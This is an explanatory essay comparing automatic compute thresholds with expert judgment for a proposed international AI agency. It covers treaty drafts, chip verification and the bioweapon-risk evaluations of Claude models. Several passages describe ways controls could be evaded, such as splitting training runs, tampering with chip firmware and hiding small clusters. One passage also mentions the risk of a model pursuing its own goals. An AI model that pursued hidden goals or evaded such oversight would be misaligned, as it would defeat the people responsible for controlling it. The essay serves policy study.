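# Automatic technical triggers versus staff judgment in an international AI agency

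## What an international AI agency would have to decide, and who could decide it

An international AI agency is a proposed body through which states would jointly oversee the most capable AI systems. Several proposals for one borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Any such agency would need a way to identify the few AI projects that warrant restrictions.

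Suppose a company is about to train a larger model than any it has built before. It could need a licence because the planned run exceeds an amount of computation that member states wrote into a treaty. This is an example of an automatic trigger, or bright line, which is a measurable condition, fixed in advance, that brings a legal consequence without anyone judging how dangerous the case is. Alternatively, the agency could decide whether the run may go ahead using staff judgment, which is a conclusion about capability or risk that its experts reach by weighing evidence under a general criterion. For example, they might study the plans and the company's previous model, and expect the new one to be able to break into well-defended computer networks.

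The question can come up more than once in the life of a model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a path in which companies at first only notify regulators of large training runs. Later they submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as nuclear plant operators do, and eventually they need approval before they start, as for a rocket launch. A second decision comes before release, when regulators have test results to look at. Belfield would have national governments give approval, while an International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor their regimes. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of proposals made since 2023, go further and would give an international network of government AI safety institutes the authority to pause development. Under some of the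 drafts they reviewed, only a joint international laboratory could train models above a certain size.

### Organs, findings and decisions

International agencies tend to have the same three organs under different names. An assembly of all member states meets about once a year, approves the budget and adopts the main rules. A smaller council of state representatives (the IAEA's is the Board of Governors) meets more often and makes most of the political decisions between assemblies. The secretariat is the permanent staff of inspectors, scientists and lawyers. The member states choose its head, the Director-General, who is still not supposed to take instructions from any government.

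Restricting a model involves two acts, and it matters which organ performs each. The first is a finding, the agency's official statement that a fact holds, for example that a model can give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. The second is the decision on how to respond. Under the IAEA's statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board then makes the formal finding, calls on the state to remedy the non-compliance and reports the matter to the UN Security Council. The staff therefore supply the evidence, while the state representatives on the Board decide both the finding and the response. The founders of an AI agency could copy this arrangement, let the staff make the finding and leave only the response to a council vote, or write the response into the treaty so that it follows from the staff's finding without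 a vote.

With an automatic trigger, the agency only has to establish something like "this run used more computation than the treaty allows". States made the decision years earlier, when they agreed on the limit and on the consequences for anyone who exceeded it.

Belfield proposes restricting chip imports as the penalty for a company or country that ignored the agency. The most advanced AI chips come from a very concentrated supply chain, and states without a certified regulatory regime would lose the right to import them.

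### Rules and standards

Lawyers have an old distinction that fits this choice well. A legislature that sets a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour has written a rule. It fixed the content beforehand, and the police officer at the roadside needs only a reading from the radar gun. A legislature that tells people to "drive safely" has written a standard. Somebody has to fill in the content afterwards, usually an officer or a judge who considers the road, the weather and the driver. An automatic trigger is a rule in this sense, while agency staff who ask whether a model "poses an unacceptable risk" are applying a standard. (A council could apply the same standard by voting, which would be judgment too, though of a more political sort.)

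The two forms fail in different ways. A speed limit forbids driving at 60 on an empty, straight road at dawn, which endangers nobody, but allows driving at 45 on black ice, which may kill someone. An AI agency's fixed trigger could likewise restrict a harmless system (a false alarm) or fail to restrict a dangerous one (a miss). An officer applying "drive safely" could judge both drivers correctly, but drivers cannot be sure in advance what counts as safe, and two officers may disagree. Economists of law have long argued about which form costs less to write, obey and enforce.

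In practice, the difference between rules and standards is one of degree. Speed limits have exceptions for ambulances, and after enough court cases, a requirement to drive "safely" acquires a fairly definite meaning. The AI proposals can also be misleading because they use the word "threshold" for both rules and standards. Most of the drafts that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set a threshold in units of computation, but a draft framework convention by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposes thresholds of "tolerable" and "unacceptable" risk, which are standards.

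### What there is to measure

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which some rule applies. Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Belfield puts the training computation for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and for GPT-4 (2023) at about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. A common rule of thumb is that the FLOP needed for training equal six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training text). A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

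That rule of thumb covers only the first of two main stages of training. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a large body of text, and after each batch the training program adjusts the parameters to make those predictions slightly better. Pretraining loss measures how badly the finished model predicts text it has never seen. Researchers also express this loss as perplexity, and an agency could regulate it too. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming problems, a checker scores the attempts, and the program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This stage also uses computation, and it can add abilities that the pretrained model did not show.

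An agency could also use evaluation scores, which are a model's results on defined tests of capability, such as the share of expert-level biology questions it answers correctly or of simulated networks it breaks into. A score is much more direct evidence of danger than a count of arithmetic steps. Belfield acknowledges this and would prefer to tie regulation directly to capabilities, but developers often learn what a system can do only after training or even releasing it. By then a thief may have copied the model. A company knows how much computation it will use before training starts, because it has to budget for the chips and electricity.

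Experts face the same timing problem, because they cannot test a system that does not exist yet. Before a training run begins, they have only plans, forecasts and the previous model to go on. It is therefore harder for staff to judge whether a company may train a model than whether it may release one.

### Five points at which someone must judge

An automatic trigger removes human judgment about how dangerous a particular case is. People still have to use judgment in choosing the measure, setting the threshold, measuring, applying the result and revising the threshold.

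The agency would have to choose an observable quantity that tracks the danger well enough to stand in for it. Advocates of using compute point out that outsiders can detect it, count it and cut off access to it. The alternatives that Scholefield and colleagues collected all have drawbacks. The number of parameters correlates with training compute but is harder to monitor. There is no standard way to measure the quality of training data. The campaign group PauseAI would include models that their makers expect to be more capable than GPT-4, but concedes that those capabilities are hard to predict and that the threshold may be hard to enforce. Compute is also an imperfect measure, because its link to capability is an observed regularity rather than a law of nature, and the link between capability and risk is looser still.

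Someone must then set the compute threshold. Published drafts for international agreements put it between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, which by Belfield's figures is roughly the range from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Those models differ so much in capability that differences in technical estimates alone are unlikely to explain the range. The drafters also disagree about how much risk to accept, how many harmless projects to burden, and what should happen to a developer above the threshold.

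Measurement requires some judgment. Specialists disagree about whether a count of computation should include only pretraining, or also the later stages of training and even the computation a model uses when people run it. The agency must also decide whether to accept the company's own count. Belfield mentions a proposal for checking it, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run, but the auditor learns nothing about what it was computing. Evaluation scores are less stable, because small changes in how the tester words the questions can shift the result significantly.

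Applying the result means deciding what should follow from a measurement. If a company trains a model to just under the threshold and a subsidiary in another country then trains it further, someone has to decide whether that counts as one run or two. Test scores are harder to apply. Scholefield and colleagues cite an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model which fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one which passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is very different from helping an amateur build a weapon. If he is right, a low score is a better reason to leave a model alone than a high score is to stop it. A treaty can also shift the burden of proof. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who wrote one of the drafts with a compute limit, would have developers supply affirmative evidence of safety, and someone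 would then have to decide whether the evidence is good enough.

The number also needs revising, and proposals differ on who should do it, how often, and in which direction. Miotti and Wasil would have the member states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two researchers on compute regulation, think a revision every couple of months may be necessary, but it is hard to imagine a conference of governments moving that fast. Existing law mostly gives the job to officials. Scholefield and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act gives it to the EU AI Office, and that President Biden's executive order of 2023, since revoked, gave it to the Secretary of Commerce. Belfield expects the number to rise over time so that it still covers only a handful of the largest systems. Most treaty drafters worry about better algorithms, which are a reason to lower the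 number because they let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Both positions make sense, but raising the number keeps the focus on the leading developers, whereas lowering it keeps the focus on any system that reaches a fixed level of danger.

When staff judge case by case, the same experts choose what to examine, decide how much is too much, and revise their judgments as the technology changes. An automatic trigger divides this work among different people at different times: diplomats who negotiate the threshold, technicians who take the measurements, and whoever has the power to revise the threshold.

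### Where things stood in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, governments were often discussing international oversight of AI, but not whether an agency should rely on automatic triggers or staff judgment. At the opening of the UN General Assembly in September, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 states in declaring that AI has to remain under human control, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of the technology. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common standards for testing models. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed these calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for strict limits on AI, but wanted every country to license AI systems both before development and before release. Deciding whether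 a system is "under human control" would require judgment, and the states that adopted this standard have yet to say who would apply it.

The United States, where most of the leading developers are, does not want such a body. At the same General Assembly, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that by early October he had also turned down calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping.

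The US government's own arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers of control the companies promise: internal monitoring of what their models can do, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the rest. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the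 one-page text as deliberately light-touch, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

The accord sets no numerical threshold. The layer-by-layer account in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) contains no amount of compute, test score or level of capability at which a company must stop. The outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls work as the company intended. Each signatory therefore keeps all five points of judgment for itself, at least until the "laws or regulations" that the text mentions as a possibility take effect.

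In June, Trump ordered a separate voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, which was complete by August. The White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, says the framework covers general-purpose systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". That is also a standard, and its content changes whenever a better model appears. The administration had already shown in June that it could act against particular systems, when it applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forced their removal from public access.

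## The case for automatic triggers

Most advocates of automatic triggers would rather regulate AI systems based on their capabilities. They settle for measuring computation because they fear that a test after training may come too late.

The most detailed version of this view comes from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to prevent superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until someone knows how to build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would forbid every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, potentially for decades. The treaty by Miotti and Wasil includes a ban at the same threshold.

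Aguirre (2025), in *Chapter 8* of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, would set the threshold for a ban a thousand times higher, but gives the clearest reason for having a number at all. Governments have to prevent some developments, chiefly a runaway to superintelligence, and manage others. Aguirre expects managing powerful general-purpose systems to involve many grey areas, which call for strong institutions. But when rivals agree to a prohibition, each must be able to tell whether the other is complying, so the limits should be hard and "as unambiguous as possible".

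Heim and Koessler defend a milder use of compute thresholds, as a first filter, and so do Erben and colleagues, who wrote for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Officials would look more closely at any model that passes the threshold, then use other evidence to decide what to do about it. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose likewise uses its threshold to trigger oversight rather than a ban. If a filter flags a model by mistake, the company faces some paperwork and perhaps an audit, whereas under MIRI's draft it would lose the model.

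### The numbers in the drafts

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, lists the thresholds in four proposals. One is the "compute pause button" that *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes states build into the chip supply. Another is *A Narrow Path* (2025), a plan Miotti wrote with other colleagues. The survey does not cover the separate treaty by Miotti and Wasil, so the row for it below comes from the treaty itself.

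| Draft | Ban above (FLOP) | Lesser duty above (FLOP) | Lesser duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²⁴ | 10²¹ | Show that safeguards are in place |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ (10²³ for further training of an existing model) | 10²² | Obtain approval and accept monitoring |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | None | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Obtain a licence |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Report the computation |

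The survey presents two proposals as stricter than they are in the drafts. It lists 10²⁵ as a ban in the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, who mention it only as an example of an initial ceiling that would bring closer scrutiny. It also lists 10²⁵ as Aguirre's licensing level, but in his chapter that level requires only reports, and licences depend on capability. The licence in *A Narrow Path* does match the training licence in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a policy brief from ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence.

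The drafts count training computation differently. Scher and colleagues convert operations to their 16-bit equivalent or take the raw number, whichever is higher. Miotti and Wasil define FLOP as 32-bit operations, which leaves open how to count the less precise arithmetic that most large training runs use. When a small model learns from a larger model's output, the accounting rules in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* add the larger model's training computation to the small model's total. The same run could therefore be legal under one draft and illegal under another with a similar threshold.

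These differences are much smaller than the thousandfold gap between the bans, which reflects different aims. When Aguirre's chapter came out in February 2025, no one had used as much as 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model, so a ban at that level would not have forced any developer to shrink its projects. MIRI set its threshold below the compute used to train models that already existed.

### Acting before the model exists

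The argument from timing is strongest if a finished model is hard to contain. Aguirre points out that once a company has spent a great deal on a system, it will face enormous pressure to use it, and others will be tempted to leak or steal the system. A compute threshold lets the agency intervene before these pressures arise. Developers are also less likely to cross a compute threshold by accident than a capability limit, since a dangerous ability may appear without warning. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that evaluations cover only the dangers that testers have thought of.

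Critics object that computation is a poor guide to capability, and advocates concede much of this. With better data and algorithms, a small training run can produce a more capable model than a large one, and researchers know less about how computation used after pretraining affects capability. Aguirre admits that a compute limit is imprecise and would supplement it with legal liability and licences. Advocates who want the limit only as a filter can accept a rough measure, because a closer review follows.

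MIRI's draft tries to hold the other factors constant by restricting research into better training methods and having inspectors check that monitored runs use only techniques on an approved list. If that worked, a given amount of computation would continue to produce roughly equally capable models. However, the restrictions would be a heavy burden, and the scheme reintroduces judgment because the coalition's technical staff would decide which techniques to approve and what research to forbid.

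### Checking a rival's compliance

Governments that distrust each other are unlikely to accept a limit they cannot check. Advocates of automatic triggers have a good argument that limits on AI can be checked physically. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could follow new chips from these factories into monitored data centres, watch what they do and, as a last resort, cut the power.

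Finding the chips that companies already own is much harder. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, but roughly a million might remain unaccounted for. Satellites can reliably spot a site with the computing speed of about 10,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip), because it draws 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. In one test, a program that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below it. A site with the computing speed of a hundred H100s fits in a 12-metre container with the same sort of air conditioning as an ordinary commercial building.

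This is a serious problem for any agreement, but it does not favour staff judgment, because experts cannot evaluate a model in a hidden container either. The limits of detection affect how low states can set a ban and still enforce it.

### A limit that is hard to bend

Officials have much less room to go easy on an ally's company, or be strict with a rival's, when they compare a model's total training compute with a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP than when they judge whether the model poses an unacceptable risk. *Beyond the Threshold*, an essay on compute governance, argues that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP either took place or did not, while tests of capability rely on contested benchmarks.

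Aguirre's scheme shows how firm a compute limit can be. The *Appendixes* sort systems into tiers by autonomy, generality and intelligence, all of which someone has to judge. Even in the highest tier, a developer can get approval with a good enough safety plan. But no system above 10²⁷ FLOP can be approved, whatever its safety plan, until states agree to lift the cap.

Scher and colleagues argue that numerical limits prevent disputes over what words mean, and they cite precedents from arms control. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the displacement of warships and required the signatories to scrap dozens of them. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The START treaty of 1991 required each of them to retire more than 4,000 warheads. Scher and colleagues add that these precedents show what states will agree to, but not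 whether the agreements work.

The test limit also shows how a numerical limit can shift arguments to measurement. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, while many seismologists thought the administration was overestimating the explosions. The size of an explosion has a right answer, and better instruments bring people closer to it. The two governments agreed on better measurements, and the treaty entered into force in 1990. A dispute over how many operations a training run used would also have a right answer, but a dispute over whether two related runs are really one would not, unless the treaty had defined a run very carefully.

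### Acting without a vote

Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China initially make up the Executive Council, and either can block a new measure. If the council had to vote on every dangerous project, each government could protect its own companies. The automatic ban at 10²⁴ FLOP needs no such vote, because both governments would have accepted it when they joined.

The ban applies unless someone acts to relax it, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars. If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, another version of the same draft, requires a two-thirds majority of the council for an exemption. That version reverses the default for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, which may go ahead if the agency neither answers nor asks for more time within 30 days. If the agency were deadlocked, the largest runs would therefore stay banned, but medium-sized ones could go ahead.

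People would still have to enforce a ban. MIRI's Executive Council also approves challenge inspections, which are surprise visits to suspected sites, and governments would have to decide how to punish a violation. Al Ramiah and colleagues would automate part of this enforcement with chips that count their own operations and stop when they reach a licensed amount. They think a version in firmware, the software built into a chip, could be ready within a year, but a well-resourced owner might tamper with it. Tamper-resistant hardware needs several years of research, and a developer might evade either version by splitting a large run into small ones. Even so, engineers can program a chip to stop after a set number of operations, which they cannot do with a standard such as "unacceptable risk".

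A fixed limit may also protect staff from pressure. Suppose a Director-General tells Washington that an American company's best model is too dangerous to train. A government that dislikes this prediction can attack the reasoning or the person. In MIRI's draft, the Executive Council appoints the Director-General and can recall them, so they could lose their job over it. Reporting that a run passed 10²⁴ FLOP would be safer. Staff also wouldn't have to prove what a developer intended, because the draft presumes that anyone who breaks the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

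Some of the pressure would move to the exemptions, which depend on the Director-General's opinion that an activity is safe. But a government has to ask for an exemption, and its rival on the council can veto it.

### Why 10²⁴ and 10²²

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains how the team chose its thresholds. The team wanted people to have the most advanced AI that would not substantially increase the risk of catastrophe. A limit below that point wastes a great deal of value, and a limit above it could be disastrous. The team writes that "nobody knows" where that point is.

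Developers can predict fairly well how pretraining loss falls as computation rises, using scaling laws fitted to the results of many training runs. But the loss does not directly show whether a model can automate AI research, so someone would have to link it to real abilities. The laws also assume fixed algorithms and data quality, and both were improving quickly when the team wrote.

The two numbers are therefore gambles, as the team calls them. The gamble at 10²⁴ is that nobody can build superintelligence with that much computation and the methods and data that exist when the agreement begins. The gamble at 10²² is that nobody can build it with less computation than that, even after secret research into better methods.

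The team chose a lower compute threshold for the ban for several reasons. AI companies had begun to say that they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and anecdotes suggested that AI was speeding up AI research. The team compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, when the right response is to brake. It also expected any agreement to take one or two years to come into effect. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would by then achieve what required 3 to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the time of writing. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model not far behind the leaders, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

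The limit would ban training runs that cost around a million dollars. MIRI did not consider even the leading models of the time dangerous in the relevant sense, so it knowingly chose a limit that would produce false alarms. Since people could keep using existing models, the main loss would be future improvements. That is still a very large loss to someone who thinks that superintelligence is far off or that developers will manage to control it. Such a person disagrees with MIRI about the danger, and a better estimate of FLOP would not settle that disagreement.

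The 10²² threshold had to be high enough that hobbyists and ordinary computer users would not reach it by mistake. Developers above it would submit their code and data and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

MIRI's draft also limits hardware, to keep people from training in private. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. One H100 performs at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 16 of them perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. They would need about 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at that speed, and twice as long at half that speed. The team thinks a run of this unprecedented length might attract attention.

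By the same arithmetic, the approval threshold of 10²² FLOP is harder to enforce than the ban. A legal, unmonitored cluster of 16 chips would pass it in about a week, so the owner could skip the approval process without inspectors ever seeing the hardware. A hidden container with 100 H100s could reach the banned level in about four months at full speed. MIRI admits that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 chips.

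Aguirre's ban is much easier to police. Even 10,000 H100s, a cluster large enough to see by satellite, would take more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. MIRI agrees that higher limits are easier to monitor, but gave this little weight. States that doubt they can find small clusters might prefer a higher limit, although it would also give developers more room to legally train a dangerous model.

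## The case for staff judgment

Even if inspectors could find every hidden cluster, they would learn how much computation a company had used but very little about what the finished model could do. Supporters of staff judgment think danger depends on what a system can do and how people use it. In their view, no single number measures either, so someone has to examine the system.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, made the case against the numbers at length. At the time, no model in use had reached the American reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and neither the United States nor the EU had explained why it chose its number. Hooker argued that hard limits suit things that change slowly, such as the effect of alcohol on drivers, whereas the relationship between computation and performance was changing every year. For example, Aya 23, a model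 with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. (This comparison may exaggerate the point, since a small model can still use a lot of computation if it trains on enough text.)

Cohere's policy paper *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) adds that capability is not the same as risk either. Two equally capable models can pose different levels of risk because of their training data, the safety work that went into them, or the setting in which people use them. Cohere, where Hooker led a research lab, develops AI models and so had a stake in which ones regulators would single out.

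Later papers give new grounds for this critique. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats it and points to developers who improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, or who adapt an existing model for typically less than 1% of the computation that pretraining took. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo 2025) explains that while progress came mainly from bigger pretraining runs, regulators could roughly predict what a run would produce and concentrate on the few companies able to afford one. Caputo thought this period was probably ending, and wanted regulators to demand more openness from developers and build enough expertise to follow the technology as it changed.

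These objections to relying on training compute are only half of a case for staff judgment. Hooker proposes that regulators instead rank models on an index of several measures and look closely at the top 5 to 10 per cent, so that the threshold would move automatically as models improved. Such an index would not easily go out of date, but it would pick out the same share of models whether all of them were dangerous or none were. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call the debate over whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds "misguided", since regulators can use both. Advocates of staff judgment must also show that experts can weigh evidence that no formula would combine correctly.

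### How experts reach a finding

In May 2025 Anthropic put stronger safeguards on a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Company staff made both the finding and the decision. An international agency might divide these two tasks between its organs, but its experts would probably go through steps similar to those Anthropic described in the model's system card, a report on how it tested the model.

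The staff began with a threat scenario. The company had promised the safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The testers focused on biological weapons that could cause a pandemic, and compared what people could achieve with the model's help to what they could achieve with the tools of 2023.

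They then ran a series of tests, and for most of them the company had set a level that would cause concern.

| Test | Level of concern | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | 22.1%, the average for experts | Above it, as was the previous model |
| Questions about biological weapons | At least as good as experts on 27 of 33 | Better than experts on 17 |
| First long virology task | Above 80% (below 50% rules out concern) | 83% |
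| Second long virology task | Above 80% (below 50% rules out concern) | 72% |
| Designing virus DNA that gets past suppliers' screening | A design that works and evades several screening methods | Some designs worked and some evaded screening, but none did both |
| Questions on laboratory methods | Human level on all four sets | Human level on three |

An automatic trigger tied to the first test would also have flagged the older model, which the company had judged safe to release without the stronger safeguards. A trigger tied to the second test would have flagged neither model. The staff gave both tests little weight because models had become too capable for the first and human graders marked the second inconsistently.

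Quiz results also don't show whether a model would help someone planning an attack. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that testers need trials with real people and should compare the model with the internet, which an attacker would otherwise use. In the trial for Claude Opus 4, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%.

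That made the Opus 4 group 2.53 times as good. In its own analysis, Anthropic had put the acceptable limit at 2.8 times and significant additional risk at 5 times, so the model passed. Every participant also made at least one mistake that would have wrecked the plan. The staff still decided that 2.53 was too close to the limit to rule out the danger, which seems right for such a small trial. If the internet group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been above 2.8.

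Deloitte's biosecurity staff also spent three days red-teaming the model, which means trying to draw harmful behaviour out of it. They had no score to compare it with, and had to report on whether releasing the model without the stronger safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk. They found substantially more risk in some parts of the path to a weapon, but also errors that would have stopped many attackers.

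A model can fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not know how to bring it out. The staff therefore used versions of the model that would not refuse requests, gave them search and research tools, and rewrote the prompts after failures. They still did not know how much an attacker's hands-on laboratory skill matters, or how well a good plan on paper translates into a weapon. A 2024 laboratory pilot had found no sign that Claude helped, but it involved only eight people and fairly basic tasks.

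The burden of proof in Anthropic's policy settled the decision despite this uncertainty. When Anthropic announced the safeguards, it explained that the policy required them both for a model that reached the threshold and for one that the company had not yet shown to be far enough below it. The company could remove them if later tests were reassuring. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model in the same release, raised scores in the human trial by a factor of only 1.70, and the staff approved its release under the ordinary safeguards.

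Supporters of staff judgment can fairly say that the experts noticed a danger that the 2.8 limit would have missed. But the same freedom would have let them approve a model that breached the limit. *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access* (Bello, 2026) describes a similar case. In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that a new model met the wording of its original threshold for chemical and biological weapons "under a very literal reading", but said that the model did not pose the level of risk the wording was meant to capture. In May it rewrote the threshold. The company may have been right about the risk, but an outsider would find it hard to tell whether it changed the threshold to correct a mistake or because the change was convenient.

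The judgments have also become harder. Anthropic now has a separate, higher threshold for help with novel weapons. In June 2026 it found that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross this threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial online summary of Anthropic's tests, the policy the company adopted that February puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. *Section 2* also reports that many of the tests were already too easy for one of the first models judged this way. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the company's decision on that model, but thought the process behind it was "breaking down" and might well lead to the wrong decision on a later one.

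### Making the developer argue for safety

Agency staff could leave part of this work to the developer by requiring a safety case, a structured argument that its system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer states an overall claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The staff then look for weak evidence and for dangers that the argument leaves out.

A developer can argue that its model is incapable of the harm, or that the model is capable but safeguards will stop people from misusing it. A compute threshold cannot account for the second kind of argument, because a model behind strong filters took the same computation to train as a copy that anyone can download. Anthropic came close to making this kind of argument for Claude Opus 4. Its report on the safeguards sets out seven criteria for showing that they can withstand "persistent attempts to misuse"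 the model, presents results from red-teaming, automated tests and a program that paid outsiders to find flaws, and argues that the measures are sufficient overall. For models able to do the job of a junior AI researcher, Anthropic promised an "affirmative case" that would identify the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how the company had reduced them to an acceptable level.

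Safety cases make the party that knows most about a system do the work of showing that it is safe. But they also let that party choose the evidence, so their value depends on how well the agency's staff review them. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, as saying that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. An agency that demanded proof of safety might therefore never approve anything, and one that accepted weaker evidence would have to decide how much was enough.

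### When a rule is worth writing

Expert review is expensive, and Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, offers a way to judge when it is worth the money. A rule usually costs more to create, because lawmakers have to settle its content in advance, while a standard costs more each time someone obeys or applies it. Rules are more economical when many similar cases will arise, because lawmakers settle the question once for all of them. A tax office that handles millions of similar payslips needs rules, but a competition authority that reviews a few large and very different mergers a year can study each one individually.

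Suppose a rule takes *R* staff-years to write and *r* to apply to each case, while a standard takes *S* to write and *s* to apply. The rule takes less staff time overall once the number of cases exceeds (*R* − *S*) / (*s* − *r*). As an invented example, suppose experts need 100 staff-years to work out a good numerical limit and a tenth of a staff-year to check each model against it, while a one-line standard takes 2 staff-years to negotiate and 5 to apply to each model. The rule then starts to save time after 98 / 4.9 = 20 models. If a new training method makes the limit obsolete after ten models, the agency has to work out a new one before the first has saved any time overall.

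On this reasoning, frontier models look well suited to a standard, since there are few of them and each generation differs from the last. But their number may grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. Caputo worries that a growing number of capable developers could overwhelm even the UK's institute, and Hooker notes that governments are already very short of technical staff. Caputo suggests that regulators could assess similar models as a group and automate many of the tests. That would help, but as staff rely more on standard tests and categories, their judgment comes to resemble a rule.

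Kaplow also separates timing from complexity. A rule can be elaborate and a standard can be crude, so some of the errors that people blame on rules come from keeping them simple. An AI treaty could set different compute limits for different kinds of model, or use an index like Hooker's, and still leave nothing for staff to decide. More elaborate rules would reduce the advantage of experts in familiar cases, but would reduce it less for a model with a kind of ability that the drafters had never seen.

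The formula also leaves out delay. A competition authority can hold up a merger for months at some cost to the companies, but AI developers release models faster than that. Anthropic alone published system cards for four models between April and the beginning of September 2026. If staff needed half a year to review each model, they would be ruling on models that had already been replaced. The law could keep each model off the market until its review was finished, but companies would then press hard for shorter reviews.

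### Delay, distrust and guesswork

MIRI's main worry is that experts can only test a model once it exists. Staff can reduce the resulting delay by looking ahead. When Anthropic released the model before Claude Opus 4, it judged that the next models might need stronger safeguards and began preparing those safeguards. Testers can also start on unfinished versions, as Anthropic did in the human trial for Claude Sonnet 4, although the early version was probably less capable than the final one.

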